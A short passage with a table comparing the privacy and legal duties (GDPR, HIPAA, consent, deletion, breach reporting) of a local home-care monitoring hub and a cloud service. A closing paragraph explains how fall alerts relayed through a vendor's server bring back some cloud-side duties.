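| Duty | Local hub | Cloud service |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis for using health data | Usually none needed by a private household in the EU; a care agency still needs one | The vendor or agency needs one |
| Contract with a model provider | Not needed | Needed under the GDPR, and under HIPAA where it applies |
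| Safeguards for data leaving the EU | Not needed | Needed |
| Deletion on request | The household deletes its own records; an agency may have to respond to requests | The vendor must delete and tell its suppliers |
| Breach reports | The vendor has no clips to lose; an agency remains responsible for its records | The vendor or agency may have to report |
| Consent to record speech | Still needed | Still needed |
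| Truthful privacy claims | Still needed | Still needed |

Few products fit the middle column completely. If the hub sends "Fall, bedroom, 2:04 a.m." through the vendor's server, the vendor handles health data about a customer it can identify, and most of the duties in the right-hand column apply to that alert. The vendor still doesn't have those duties for the video, which it never receives and which no court can order it to preserve.
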